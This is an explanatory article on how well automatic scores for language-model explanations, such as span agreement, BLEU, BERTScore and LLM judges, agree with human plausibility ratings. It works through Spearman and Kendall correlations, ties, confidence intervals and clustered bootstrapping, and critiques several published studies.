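# Validating automatic explanation metrics against human plausibility ratings: what rank correlation shows and where it stops

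## Explanations, plausibility ratings and automatic scores

In research on language models, an explanation is whatever a model gives as its reasons for an output. It can be words picked out of the input, a written justification, or both. Its plausibility is how convincing people find it. Researchers can measure plausibility by asking people to rate explanations, usually from 1 to 5, or they can compute an automatic score for each explanation without asking anyone to judge that particular explanation. To justify relying on such a score, they collect ratings for a sample of explanations and report how well the scores and ratings agree. They most often report a Spearman correlation, which measures how similarly the scores and ratings rank the same explanations.

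Natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the hypothesis) follows from another (the premise), supplies a small case. The premise is "It was raining, so she took an umbrella." The hypothesis is "She used an umbrella because it was raining." The model answers "entailment", meaning that the hypothesis follows. As evidence it cites "It was raining" and "took an umbrella" from the premise, and it adds a sentence: "The premise mentions rain and taking an umbrella, which supports the hypothesis." The pair comes from Banerjee, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Interpretation*, a study of explanations in five languages; the citations are translations from its Hindi version. Suppose that an annotator who never saw the model's answer marked three words as the evidence: "raining" and "umbrella" in the premise, and "umbrella" again in the hypothesis. A rater then reads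 the two sentences, the label and the model's written sentence, and answers the study's question: "How convincing is this explanation as a justification of the predicted label?" Say the answer is 4 out of 5. (That rating is invented; the rest of the section needs only that there is one.)

The model's output contains two kinds of explanation. The cited words are a rationale, a part of the input offered as evidence for the label. The added sentence is a free-text explanation, which can contain words and ideas that are not in the input. In *e-SNLI*, Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) collected human explanations for a large set of inference problems, and much later work uses these as references. According to *NILE* (2020), annotators first highlighted the words that could explain the label and then wrote an explanation using those words, so e-SNLI has both a human rationale and a human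 free-text explanation for the same problem.

Plausibility is only one desirable property of an explanation. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguished it from faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the process behind the model's output, and criticized many authors for conflating the two. The umbrella explanation is plausible enough, but nobody can tell from reading it whether it is faithful. The model may have answered "entailment" merely because the two sentences share most of their words. To find out, a researcher has to change the input, for instance by masking the cited words and checking whether the label changes.

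Jacovi and Goldberg concluded that people's judgements of quality should play no part in testing faithfulness, since anyone able to recognise a faithful explanation would already understand the model and would not need one. They imagined a judge who receives a model's prediction about whether a defendant will reoffend, with an explanation, and believes the explanation reflects the model's reasoning. In that situation, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. Human ratings measure plausibility, so a score that tracked them perfectly would still measure only plausibility.

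### Scores for marked words

The usual scores for rationales count overlap with words that a person marked. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, brought together seven datasets with human rationales and proposed a common set of measures for them. The simplest is token-level F1, where a token is roughly a word. Precision is the share of the model's words that the annotator also marked, recall is the share of the annotator's words that the model also cited, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. Banerjee and colleagues call this quantity span agreement and write it in one step. With M for the set of word positions the model cites and H for the set the human marked,

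span agreement = 2 × |M ∩ H| / (|M| + |H|).

The model cites six words of the premise, and the annotator marked three words in all. Two of these match: "raining" and "umbrella" in the premise. The second "umbrella" does not count because it is at a different position. Span agreement is therefore 2 × 2 / (6 + 3), or 0.44.

Intersection over union divides the shared words by all the words that either party chose, which gives 2/7, or 0.29. DeYoung and colleagues apply it to one span at a time and count a cited span as a match if its overlap with some human span is more than half of their union. They then compute F1 from the matches. "It was raining" against "raining" and "took an umbrella" against "umbrella" each give 1/3, so neither span matches and the score is 0. An explanation that most readers would accept thus gets 0.44 or 0, depending on how the scorer treats a few small words around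 the important ones.

Some models give every word a weight instead of selecting words. DeYoung and colleagues score these models by the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC). The scorer gradually lowers the weight a word needs to count as selected, and records precision (P) and recall (R) at each step n. Palikhe, Wang and colleagues (2025) write the area as the sum of (Rₙ − Rₙ₋₁) × Pₙ in their survey, *Towards Transparent AI*. If the model ranked the annotator's three words first, third and fourth, precision at those points would be 1, 2/3 and 3/4, and the area would be their average, 0.81.

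F1 is known to give credit for chance agreement. If an annotator marks half of a text and a model picks half of it at random, the expected F1 is about 0.5. If both fractions are a tenth, it is about 0.1. For this reason, Brandl and Eberle (2024), in *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*, preferred Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance. In the umbrella case, with 16 words of input, kappa is 0.26.

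All of these numbers depend on treating the human marks as correct, but the marks are imperfect. When DeYoung and colleagues compared individual e-SNLI annotators with the majority of three, the average F1 was 0.80, and even that was inflated because each annotator's own vote counted toward the majority. A careful person scored as if they were a model would therefore fall short of 1. For neutral pairs, where the hypothesis neither follows from the premise nor contradicts it, e-SNLI annotators could mark words only in the hypothesis, so a model that cites a premise word loses precision however relevant the word is. Annotators also leave out relevant words. In an example from *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (Carton, Rathore and Tan, 2020), the claim is that the album *No Way Out* came out in 1997, but the human rationale omits the album's title.

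For e-SNLI, Banerjee and colleagues took the annotator's written explanation, rather than the highlighted words, and looked for stretches of it that recur exactly in the input. Their worked example lists the three words used above, but their stated rule discards any match shorter than two words, and the written explanation contains "rain", not "raining". The rule would therefore keep only "an umbrella", once in each sentence, and span agreement would be 0.40 instead of 0.44. The difference is small in this case, but the human side of the comparison still depends on how someone phrased an explanation rather than on which words they deliberately chose as evidence.

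### Scores for free text

The older scores for written explanations come from machine translation and compare the model's text with a human reference. BLEU counts how many of the model's words and short word sequences also occur in the reference, and penalizes texts that are too short. METEOR also accepts matching stems and synonyms, and gives recall more weight than precision. BERTScore compares tokens by similarity of meaning instead of requiring exact matches. A language model turns each token into a vector that depends on its context, the scorer pairs each token with the most similar one in the other text, and the similarities are used to calculate precision, recall and F1.

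In the umbrella case, the human explanation reads "The premise states rain and taking an umbrella, which supports the hypothesis." The model's explanation differs only in using "mentions" instead of "states". BLEU, computed on sequences of up to four words without punctuation, is 0.77. Explanations rarely match this closely outside worked examples. According to *Formal Proofs as Structured Explanations* (2023), automatic evaluation of e-SNLI's written explanations is unreliable because their wording varies so much, so researchers compare samples of 50 to 100 by hand.

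BERTScore works better with paraphrase and can also be applied to cited words. Banerjee and colleagues used it this way to check span agreement. They found a Pearson correlation of 0.88 between the two scores across their experimental conditions and concluded that span agreement is a valid proxy. This is weak evidence about plausibility, because both scores compare the same cited words with the same human reference. Any fault in the reference therefore affects both scores, and neither uses raters' opinions.

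An LLM judge scores an explanation without a reference. The researcher prompts a language model with the input, the explanation and a set of instructions, and the model returns a rating or a verdict. Of the automatic scores, this is the closest in form to a human rating because anything in the explanation can affect it, but it may differ from the rating people would give.

### A reference and a reaction

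Overlap scores measure how closely an explanation resembles one that a person produced earlier, while a plausibility rating records how someone reacted to the explanation itself. High overlap often comes with high ratings, since people tend to find convincing what other people would have pointed to, but it doesn't guarantee them.

Consider a second explanation of the umbrella pair. The model cites "so" in the premise and "because" in the hypothesis, and writes: "The word 'so' makes the rain her reason for taking the umbrella." This is arguably the better explanation. Change "so" to "and" in the premise and the hypothesis no longer strictly follows, since she may have had another reason, yet the first explanation would still fit word for word. The scores run the other way:

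| Score | "Rain and umbrella" explanation | "So and because" explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Span agreement (token F1) | 0.44 | 0 |
| Intersection over union, all words | 0.29 | 0 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.26 | −0.18 |
| BLEU | 0.77 | 0 |

The second text has a BLEU score of zero because it shares single words with the reference but no two-word sequence. A rater could well give it a 5. A stricter rater might mark both explanations down because taking an umbrella is not the same as using one. No comparison with the reference would detect this problem, because the reference makes the same assumption.

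Banerjee and colleagues accept that low agreement with the human rationale does not indicate a poor explanation for one Arabic fact-checking item, where the claim is that Cairo is the capital of Egypt. The model cited only the words for "its capital is Cairo", while the human rationale also included the preceding sentence about Egypt's location. Span agreement was 0.33, although masking the words the model cited changed its verdict. Brandl and Eberle also point to earlier work in which people did not necessarily prefer human-written explanations to those of a language model.

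Banerjee and colleagues showed raters the written explanation but not the cited words, while span agreement uses only the cited words. The score and the rating therefore measure different parts of the model's answer, and a correlation between them depends on good citations and good prose tending to occur together.

The term "plausibility" often obscures the difference between matching human rationales and convincing people. DeYoung and colleagues treat agreement with human rationales as an assessment of plausibility, Brandl and Eberle define plausibility as that agreement, and Palikhe and colleagues list the overlap formulas under plausibility. Banerjee and colleagues chose the name "span agreement" because the formula captures overlap, not perceived quality. That narrower name is better because it leaves open whether people are convinced.

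### Why researchers want a substitute

Researchers use automatic scores mainly because human ratings are expensive. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, notes that human evaluation takes so much annotator time and funding that researchers often limit it to a small subset, as a quality check. *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares the cost of human and automatic checks on whether an image supports a model's written reasons for finding it persuasive. Three people spending a minute each, at the $12 an hour recommended by the crowdwork site Prolific, would cost about $0.60 per explanation. A judge built on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took two seconds and cost about $0.017, roughly 1/35 as much. For 10,000 explanations, that is $6,000 against $170. The human figure is an estimate from assumed rates, since the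 annotators in that part of the study were three of the paper's authors, and it leaves out recruitment and training. It also covers only whether the image supports the explanation, which is a narrower question than how convincing the explanation is, though a one-minute plausibility rating at the same wage would cost the same.

Overlap scores are even cheaper once the references exist. They are also repeatable, because anyone who runs the formula on the same words gets the same number, while a new panel of raters will give somewhat different ratings. This helps developers who want to compare dozens of versions of a model and cannot hire a panel for each.

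But a cheap and repeatable score may measure the wrong thing. Lee and colleagues' first judge, a plain prompt to the older model GPT-5, reached an F1 of 0.91 at identifying explanations that people had accepted, but people accepted most of them, so a judge that approves nearly everything would also score well. Its kappa against the human majority was 0.145, and its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on accepted and rejected explanations, was 57%, where guessing gives 50%. Kappa rose to 0.418 and balanced accuracy to 80% only after the researchers rewrote the instructions, added five worked examples and switched to GPT-6 Astra. Without human labels to check against, they could not have known that the first judge was poor.

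The same holds even more for overlap scores, because token F1 only counts shared words, while a judge is at least given the same question as the human raters. Whether shared words go with convincing explanations has to be tested for particular tasks, references and raters, using ratings of actual explanations. Banerjee and colleagues, for example, used such ratings and found a Spearman correlation of 0.67 between span agreement and average rating.

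## Computing Spearman correlation between scores and ratings

To validate a score, a researcher draws a sample of explanations and asks several people to rate each one. The researcher then averages each explanation's ratings, ranks the explanations once by score and once by average rating, and correlates the two sets of ranks. Several of these steps involve choices, and some that seem minor can change the correlation by 0.1 or more.

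The correlation depends partly on how the explanations are sampled. Banerjee and colleagues drew 100 explanations at random for each of three conditions: English inputs explained in English, other inputs explained in their own language, and other inputs explained in English. Choosing explanations that cover the whole range of scores usually gives a higher correlation. In *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics using Resampling Methods*, Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2021) compared two sets of human judgements on news summaries. One research team had chosen summaries by their automatic scores, and the other had chosen them uniformly at random. Correlations were generally higher in the set chosen by score. Deutsch and colleagues suspect that a mixture of good and bad summaries is easier to score, and that the random set better resembles the summaries a metric would score in practice.

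### A worked example

Suppose three people rate eight explanations, A to H, and the researcher also has a span agreement score for each. The numbers are invented. Rank 1 is the lowest, and d is an explanation's rank by score minus its rank by human rating.

| Explanation | Span agreement | Three ratings | Mean | Rank by score | Rank by people | d | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 2, 3, 4 | 3.00 | 1 | 4 | −3 | 9 |
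| B | 0.22 | 1, 2, 2 | 1.67 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0.31 | 1, 2, 3 | 2.00 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 0.40 | 2, 2, 3 | 2.33 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| E | 0.44 | 4, 4, 5 | 4.33 | 5 | 7 | −2 | 4 |
| F | 0.57 | 4, 5, 5 | 4.67 | 6 | 8 | −2 | 4 |
| G | 0.67 | 2, 4, 4 | 3.33 | 7 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| H | 0.80 | 3, 4, 4 | 3.67 | 8 | 6 | 2 | 4 |

When no two explanations share a rank, the Spearman correlation of n explanations is

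ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

The squared differences sum to 28, so ρ = 1 − (6 × 28) / (8 × 63) = 0.67. For eight items, the sum would be 0 if the rankings were identical (ρ = 1), 168 if they were opposite (ρ = −1), and 84 on average if they were unrelated (average ρ = 0).

This formula is a shortcut. In general, ρ is the Pearson correlation of the ranks. Write aᵢ and bᵢ for the two ranks of explanation i, and ā and b̄ for their means:

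ρ = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(bᵢ − b̄) / √(Σ(aᵢ − ā)² × Σ(bᵢ − b̄)²).

In the example, both means are 4.5, the numerator is 28 (by coincidence the same number as Σd²), and each sum under the root is 42. The correlation is again 28/42, or 0.67.

Kendall's τ starts from pairs of explanations. Eight explanations form 28 pairs, and the score and the raters order 21 of them alike. The other seven are A with each of B, C and D, and each of E and F with each of G and H. So

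τ = (21 − 7) / 28 = 0.50.

The two coefficients differ because ρ gives more weight to a reversed pair whose members are far apart, as *Designing Optimal Binary Rating Systems* (2018) shows for the population versions. In the sample version, the members of the seven reversed pairs are 1, 2, 3, 2, 3, 1 and 2 places apart in the score's ranking, which adds up to 14, half of Σd². Suppose instead that the score and the human ratings gave the same order for every explanation except A, which came last by score and first by rating. There would again be seven reversed pairs, and τ would still be 0.50, but the distances would add up to 28 and ρ would fall to 0.33. A single explanation with very different ranks by score and by rating can therefore lower ρ much more than τ.

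The example also shows that the correlation depends heavily on which explanations are sampled. Among A to D alone, ρ is −0.20, and among E to H it is −0.60. All of the agreement comes from the score separating the four weaker explanations from the four stronger ones. A researcher who sampled only the stronger explanations would have concluded that the score was useless or misleading.

### What ranks keep and what they discard

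Ratings from 1 to 5 are ordinal, which means a 4 is better than a 3, but the step from 3 to 4 may not be the same size as the step from 4 to 5. Pearson correlation on the raw numbers treats all steps as equal. Spearman's ρ uses ranks instead, so it doesn't require equal steps or a straight-line relationship. If ratings rise steeply as span agreement goes from 0 to 0.3 and only slightly after that, ρ can still be 1.

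Ranks also limit the influence of extreme values, because even the most extreme item in a sample of 100 is ranked 1 or 100. In *Comparing the Pearson and Spearman Correlation Coefficients Across Distributions and Sample Sizes*, De Winter, Gosling and Potter (2016) found in simulations and survey data that Spearman correlation varied less from sample to sample when the variables had heavy tails (many extreme values). Pearson varied less for normally distributed variables, although the two population values then differ by at most about 0.018. Span agreement and 5-point ratings are seldom close to normal, so Spearman is a sensible default for them.

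The drawback is that ρ ignores the distances between values. In the table, D and A are neighbours in the raters' ranking with means of 2.33 and 3.00, while E and F are neighbours with means of 4.33 and 4.67. The first gap is twice as large, but each counts as one rank. If either pair swapped places in the raters' ranking, the change in ρ would depend only on the ranks involved, however large the difference in mean ratings.

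Spearman's ρ also ignores any constant bias. If an LLM judge rated every explanation one point higher than people did, ρ would be 1 even though every rating was wrong. Squaring all the scores would leave ρ unchanged too. A high ρ therefore doesn't justify reading a span agreement of 0.6 as "convincing", or choosing a cut-off below which to reject explanations. Both require comparing the actual values.

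The researcher ranks *average* ratings, and averaging already assumes equal steps between points on the scale, a complication that the usual case for ranks leaves out. Suppose one explanation gets 4, 4 and 4, and another gets 3, 3 and 5. The first has the higher mean, 4.00 against 3.67. If the top answer counted as 7 instead of 5, which keeps the answers in the same order, the second would have the higher mean, 4.33. The raters' ranking therefore depends on the spacing of the scale, and Spearman correlation cannot remove that dependence.

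### Ties

The shortcut formula needs distinct ranks, which 5-point ratings rarely produce. *Beyond Correlation* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) points out that with 100 explanations and five possible answers, at least 20 explanations must share an answer. Averaging three ratings helps because the mean can take 13 values, but at least eight of the 100 explanations will still share one. Scores also tie; for example, every explanation that cites none of the annotator's words has a span agreement of 0.

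The standard remedy is to give tied items the average of the ranks they occupy. If the two lowest explanations have the same mean rating, each gets rank 1.5. The researcher then has to use the general formula, because the shortcut is no longer exact. The shortcut's error is small when there are few ties but can be large when there are many. Suppose the raters give all eight explanations a 5. Each explanation then has rank 4.5, Σd² is 42, and the shortcut yields ρ = 1 − 252/504 = 0.50. It yields 0.50 for any number of explanations with identical ratings, as long as the scores all differ. The general formula correctly gives an undefined result, 0/0, because ratings that never vary contain no information about whether the score orders explanations correctly.

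Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior*, compared LLM judges' assessments of emotional-support conversations with people's self-ratings from 1 to 5. The formula based on squared rank differences gave a ρ of about 0.40. After full correction for ties, the agreement was less than half of that, and Kendall's τ was 0.15. Huang and colleagues attribute this to a ceiling effect, in which many ratings crowd at the top of the scale. Standard statistical software uses the general formula, which handles ties, so applying the squared-difference formula to tied ratings is mostly a risk for people who compute ρ themselves.

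Even with the right formula, heavy ties limit ρ. If 80 of 100 explanations have a rating of 5 and the other 20 have a rating of 4, a score with 100 different values can reach a ρ of only 0.69, even if it ranks all 80 above all 20. This is because the score also orders explanations within each group, while the ratings do not. If the ratings were spread evenly over all five answers, the maximum would be 0.98. This limit comes only from the distribution of the ratings and is separate from the correlation ceiling, which comes from noise in them.

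*Statistical inference on representational geometries* (2021) recommends another way to handle ties, which is to use the expected value of ρ when ties are broken at random. Maurice Kendall had described this coefficient in 1948. Under it, a method gains nothing, on average, by predicting a tie instead of guessing an order. The plain version of Kendall's τ used above counts a tied pair as neither alike nor opposite but keeps it in the denominator. The common variant τ-b divides instead by the geometric mean of the number of untied pairs in each list, which raises the value. A paper that reports "Kendall's τ" on 5-point data should state which version it used.

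### Means, medians and rounding

The same scores and the same 24 ratings in the table can produce different correlations, depending on how the researcher combines the ratings and handles ties. Mean ratings give ρ = 0.67. If the researcher rounds each mean to a whole number, B, C and D all become 2, A and G become 3, and E and H become 4. With average ranks for these ties, ρ falls to 0.61, and random tie-breaking would give 0.58. Rounding also lowers Kendall's τ from 0.50 to 0.39, or to 0.43 in the τ-b version. If the researcher takes medians instead, G moves up to 4 because one low rating no longer pulls it down, and ρ rises to 0.70.

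Shifts of this size and larger occur in real data. Elangovan and colleagues computed Spearman correlations between human and LLM ratings of summaries, once with medians and once with means. The largest gap they highlight is between 0.49 with medians and 0.60 with means, for Claude 3 Sonnet's relevance ratings of summaries on which all three human raters agreed. Since those raters agreed, their mean and median were the same, so the whole gap came from how the researchers combined the model's 20 ratings of each summary. Medians produce more ties, since a summary that the model always rated 4 can have the same median as one that it often rated 5.

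Coarser ratings do not always lower the correlation. In *SANEval*, Pramanik, Nielsen and colleagues (2026) validated an automatic score for images rather than explanations. It rates how well a generated image matches its prompt, for instance whether it contains the right number of objects. Four people rated 500 images from 1 to 5. The Pearson correlation between the score and the rounded mean rating was 0.222, but with unrounded means it was about half that, 0.104. The Spearman correlation with the unrounded means was 0.075, which is not clearly distinguishable from zero even with 500 images. Rounding can only remove information from the ratings, so 0.222 is not better evidence than 0.104.

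Unrounded means also have a weakness, because they turn tiny differences into full ranks. *Transformation of Mean Opinion Scores* (2020) examined 18 datasets of speech-quality ratings, averaging about 50 recording conditions each. In 86% of cases, the difference between one condition's mean rating and the next was smaller than the 95% confidence interval of at least one of the two. Much of the fine ordering could therefore have been different with other listeners. The effect on Spearman correlation was strong mainly in datasets with fewer than 15 conditions. With three raters per explanation, one rater answering one point higher raises the mean by a third of a point, which is enough to tie C with D or G with H in the table.

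For most validation studies, the unrounded mean is the best choice because it uses all the ratings and creates the fewest ties. Choosing a method before seeing the correlations matters more, though. Reporting ρ for both means and medians takes one line, and a large gap between the two values is a sign that the result depends on the aggregation.

### Confidence intervals

A sample of explanations gives only an estimate of ρ. The usual way to attach an interval to it is the Fisher transformation, which stretches the scale near −1 and 1 so that the estimate's error becomes roughly normal:

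z = ½ ln((1 + ρ) / (1 − ρ)).

Spearman correlation needs a slightly larger standard error than Pearson correlation. Bonett and Wright (2000), in *Sample Size Requirements for Estimating Pearson, Kendall and Spearman Correlations*, proposed

SE(z) = √((1 + ρ²/2) / (n − 3)).

To get a 95% confidence interval, the researcher computes z, adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, and converts both ends back to the ρ scale. For ρ = 0.67 and 100 explanations, z is 0.811 and the standard error is 0.112. The interval runs from 0.591 to 1.031 on the z scale, which corresponds to 0.53 to 0.77 on the ρ scale. It extends further below 0.67 than above it because ρ cannot exceed 1.

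| Independent explanations | 95% interval around ρ = 0.67 |
|---|---|
| 8 | −0.16 to 0.94 |
| 30 | 0.37 to 0.84 |
| 100 | 0.53 to 0.77 |
| 300 | 0.59 to 0.73 |

The eight explanations in the worked example are thus compatible with no relationship. Small samples also give estimates that are slightly too low on average. De Winter and colleagues calculate that a population ρ of 0.79 yields an average estimate of 0.69 from samples of five and 0.76 from samples of 20. With 100 explanations, the main concern is the width of the interval. If Banerjee and colleagues had 100 independent explanations for each task, the interval would run from 0.58 to 0.80 for natural language inference (ρ = 0.71) and from 0.44 to 0.72 for hate-speech classification (ρ = 0.60). The difference of 0.11 between the tasks could then easily be due to chance.

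Banerjee and colleagues report p < 0.001 for each task and for the pooled data, but no confidence intervals. The p-value is the probability of a correlation at least as far from zero as the observed one if scores and ratings were unrelated. With 100 independent explanations, a ρ of about 0.33 is enough to bring it below 0.001, and with 300, about 0.19 is enough. The p-values therefore rule out a correlation of zero, which few people would have expected for a score built from human rationales, but they don't show whether the correlation is weak or strong. Deutsch and colleagues make the same criticism of older work on summaries, and add that a test against zero cannot show that one score is better than another.

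### Repeated inputs and repeated raters

The intervals above assume that explanations are sampled independently, which is often false in studies of explanations. Banerjee and colleagues used the same translated inputs in all their conditions. A single inference problem could appear in English and in four other languages, with the non-English versions explained either in their own language or in English, and each version went to two models. One problem could therefore have up to 18 explanations, which tend to resemble one another. They also share a human rationale, at least in translation, so a careless annotation can lower the span agreement of all of them.

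If 300 rated explanations came from only 50 problems, and explanations of the same problem were nearly identical, the sample would contain little more information than 50 independent explanations. The interval for 50 independent explanations is 0.46 to 0.81, compared with 0.59 to 0.73 for 300. The real loss of information would be smaller because different models and languages do produce different explanations, but the standard formula can't estimate it.

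A clustered bootstrap does. The bootstrap imitates the drawing of new samples by resampling the data in hand, and the clustered version resamples whole groups of related explanations:

1. Draw inputs at random with replacement, as many as there are in the study, so that some appear twice or more and others not at all.
2. For each input drawn, take all its explanations along with their scores and ratings.
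3. Rank the resulting explanations afresh and compute ρ.
4. Repeat this a thousand times or more, and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the results as the interval.

Drawing single explanations instead would break up the groups and usually make the interval too narrow. The procedure also avoids the Fisher transformation's assumption of normally distributed data.

If a researcher resamples only inputs, the confidence interval treats the models in the study as fixed and applies only to new inputs given to those models. To cover new models as well, the researcher has to resample models too. Deutsch and colleagues tested this with three datasets of summaries, produced by 16 to 58 summarization systems. They repeatedly split both systems and input documents into halves, computed a 95% interval on one half, and checked whether it contained the correlation found in the other. For correlations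 computed within each document and then averaged, it did so in 62 to 73% of trials when they resampled only documents, and in 88 to 93% when they resampled documents and systems together. The Fisher interval contained the correlation in every trial, but only because it was too wide to be useful. For correlations between the systems' average scores, the Fisher interval contained the correlation in only 72 to 87% of trials. Banerjee and colleagues tested two models, which is too few to resample meaningfully. Their ρ of 0.67 can support claims about new inputs to those models, but extending it to other models requires an argument from outside the data.

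Raters present the same difficulty. Banerjee and colleagues used three for each language, and if each rater judges many explanations, one rater's habits, such as favouring longer explanations, may affect many ratings. If the Hindi panel is generous, all the Hindi averages rise, which shifts the ranks once the researcher pools the languages. The researcher can include raters in the bootstrap by drawing them with replacement and recomputing the averages each time, but three raters allow only ten different combinations, all drawn from the same three people. To learn how ρ would change with a new panel, a study needs more raters rather than more ratings from the same three.

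## Correlations measured in studies of explanations

Banerjee and colleagues found a correlation of 0.67, which is high for research on explanations. In three earlier studies that compared written explanations with human references, the best correlations ranged from 0.29 to 0.50. In studies from 2026 that used language models as judges, correlations with people's ratings ranged from 0.16 to 0.81. These studies differ in what the raters read, which explanations they rated and what they were looking for, so the correlations mean little without knowing how each study was designed.

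### The ratings behind the 0.67

Banerjee and colleagues recruited three bilingual people per language on Prolific to rate how convincing the written explanations were. The raters saw the predicted label, but not the correct label or the words the model had cited. The correlation between their mean ratings and span agreement was 0.71 on e-SNLI, the inference task. It was 0.66 on FEVER, where the model decides whether a text supports a claim, and 0.60 on HateXplain, where it decides whether a post is hate speech.

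The paper's introduction describes the overall correlation of 0.67 as moderate, while an appendix describes it as strong. The main text uses this correlation to support span agreement as a proxy for plausibility, but only the appendix cautions that span agreement should not completely replace human evaluation.

The paper gives no measure of agreement among the three raters, so readers can't tell how much of the correlation's shortfall from 1 comes from noise in the ratings. It also doesn't state how many explanations the raters judged, in total or for each task, so readers can't calculate the missing confidence intervals. "100 per condition" means 300 explanations if each of the three language arrangements is one condition, 900 if every input language counts separately, and 2,700 if every task does too. If the explanations were independent, the 95% interval around 0.67 would be 0.59 to 0.73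 in the first case and 0.65 to 0.69 in the last.

The paper also omits the mean ratings for each condition. It mainly compares explanations in the language of the input with explanations in English. For one model's explanations of Bengali inference problems, span agreement rose from 0.38 to 0.51 with the switch to English, and the paper treats such rises as gains in plausibility. The raters had already judged both kinds of explanation, so their mean ratings would have shown directly whether people found the English ones more convincing.

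### What the raters did not see

Because the raters never saw the cited words, span agreement can change a lot while the text they read hardly changes. In one example from the paper, a Chinese post uses a slur for a group, calls its members trash and tells them to get out of the city. When asked to explain in Chinese, Llama 3.1 8B cited the slur and the insult, and span agreement was 0.80. When asked to explain in English, it cited the insult and the demand to leave but omitted the slur, and span agreement fell to 0.40. The first written explanation mentions a derogatory term and the word "trash", while the second mentions "trash" and the demand to leave. A rater who reads only these explanations has no obvious reason to prefer the first, although its span agreement is twice as high.

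The score and the ratings can still correlate for indirect reasons. The model produces the label, the cited words and the explanation in that order in a single pass, so the explanation can build on the cited words. A model that misunderstands an input will also tend to do badly at both citing words and explaining the label.

Wrong labels could account for a large part of the correlation. Depending on the task, language and model, 15 to 35% of the predicted labels were wrong. Human rationales support the correct label, so a model that defends a wrong one will tend to cite other words and get a low score. Raters who can read the input will often notice that the label doesn't fit, and they will give the explanation a low rating as well. In the extreme case, explanations of wrong labels take all the lowest places in both rankings, and the rankings are otherwise unrelated. For a large sample,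 the correlation is then

ρ = 3p(1 − p),

where p is the share of wrong labels. With p = 0.25, ρ is 0.56. Such a score would only separate right labels from wrong ones, which a researcher can do better by checking the labels against the answer key.

Real data will be less clear-cut, partly because an explanation can include the right words even when the model's label is wrong. The order of the three tasks also doesn't support this account, since HateXplain has the most wrong labels but the lowest correlation. Still, ρ among correctly labelled explanations could be well below 0.67, and Banerjee and colleagues do not report it.

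The quality of the references doesn't explain the order of the tasks. HateXplain's annotators marked words in the English posts directly, while the references for e-SNLI and FEVER come from matching wording, which is less exact. On e-SNLI, matching covered 72% of the words in the English explanations but only 47% in the Arabic translations. If better references were enough to raise the correlation, HateXplain would have had the highest correlation. Perhaps people disagree more about what makes a convincing explanation of hate speech, but without figures for rater agreement, this is a guess.

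On FEVER, span agreement may partly measure length. The references there come from whole evidence sentences, while the prompt asks the model for one to three short spans. If all m words that the model cites lie inside a reference of h words, precision is 1 and

span agreement = 2m / (m + h).

If every word a model quotes is in the reference, the score depends only on how much the model quotes. With a 20-word reference, quoting four of the words scores 0.33 and quoting ten scores 0.67. Span agreement averaged only 0.21 on FEVER across all models and language settings, compared with 0.45 on e-SNLI. The correlation of 0.66 might therefore arise partly because models that quote more also write fuller explanations, which raters like.

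### Earlier studies of written explanations

Researchers had tested automatic scores against ratings of explanations well before 2026, mostly with scores borrowed from machine translation. The largest of these tests is in *e-ViL* (2021), a benchmark for explanations of answers about images. Four models explained their answers on three datasets. VQA-X has fairly simple questions about pictures, VCR has commonsense questions about film scenes, and e-SNLI-VE replaces the premise in e-SNLI with an image.

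Raters first answered each question themselves, and the researchers discarded the ratings of anyone who got it wrong. The raters then judged whether the explanation justified the answer, choosing "yes", "weak yes", "weak no" or "no", which counted as 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0. Three people saw each explanation, and 3,566 explanations had at least one usable rating.

BERTScore had the highest correlation of the ten scores, with ρ = 0.293. METEOR reached 0.288, and the others were between 0.22 and 0.25. With so many explanations, the 95% interval around 0.293 is only about 0.26 to 0.32, so sampling error can't explain the low value. The results varied widely by dataset. The highest correlation was 0.44 on VQA-X, 0.21 on e-SNLI-VE and 0.14 on VCR, where BLEU showed no clear relationship with the ratings.

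*A Study of Automatic Metrics for the Evaluation of Natural Language Explanations* (Clinciu, Eshghi and Hastie, 2021) used explanations written by people. Participants described three diagrams of causes and effects, one of which showed that a burglary or an earthquake can set off an alarm. Other participants rated the descriptions from 1 to 7 for informativeness and clarity, and the researchers used top-rated descriptions as references. BLEURT, which uses a trained language model to compare a text with a reference, correlated best with the ratings, with a ρ of 0.39 for informativeness and 0.34 for clarity. METEOR, which was nearly the best metric in *e-ViL*, reached only 0.09 for informativeness, so a metric's success with one kind of explanation does not reliably predict its success with another.

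Two descriptions of the same diagram show how word overlap can mislead. The diagram links a harvest and a subsidy to the cost of a product, and the cost to whether people buy it. One participant explained these links in full sentences and got a median rating of 7 for both informativeness and clarity. Another wrote "The harvest and subsidy contribute to the cost, cost then buys??" and got 2 for informativeness and 1.5 for clarity. BLEU on single words was 0.18 for the good description and 0.28 for the bad one. BLEURT ranked them correctly, with 0.51 for the good description and 0.30 for the bad one.

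The best correlation was only 0.39, with a 95% interval of about 0.23 to 0.53, even though the design should have favoured the automatic scores. The references came from the same ratings the scores were meant to predict, so they reflected these raters' taste. The researchers also removed explanations that raters split almost evenly between high and low, which left 142 with relatively clear verdicts.

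Clinciu and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.82 between the informativeness and clarity ratings. The same people gave both ratings, and anyone who liked an explanation could raise both at once, so the correlation mainly shows that the two questions overlap. It doesn't measure agreement between people and is therefore not a suitable target for automatic scores. Agreement between people was much lower. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.38 for informativeness and 0.32 for clarity, even without the contested explanations.

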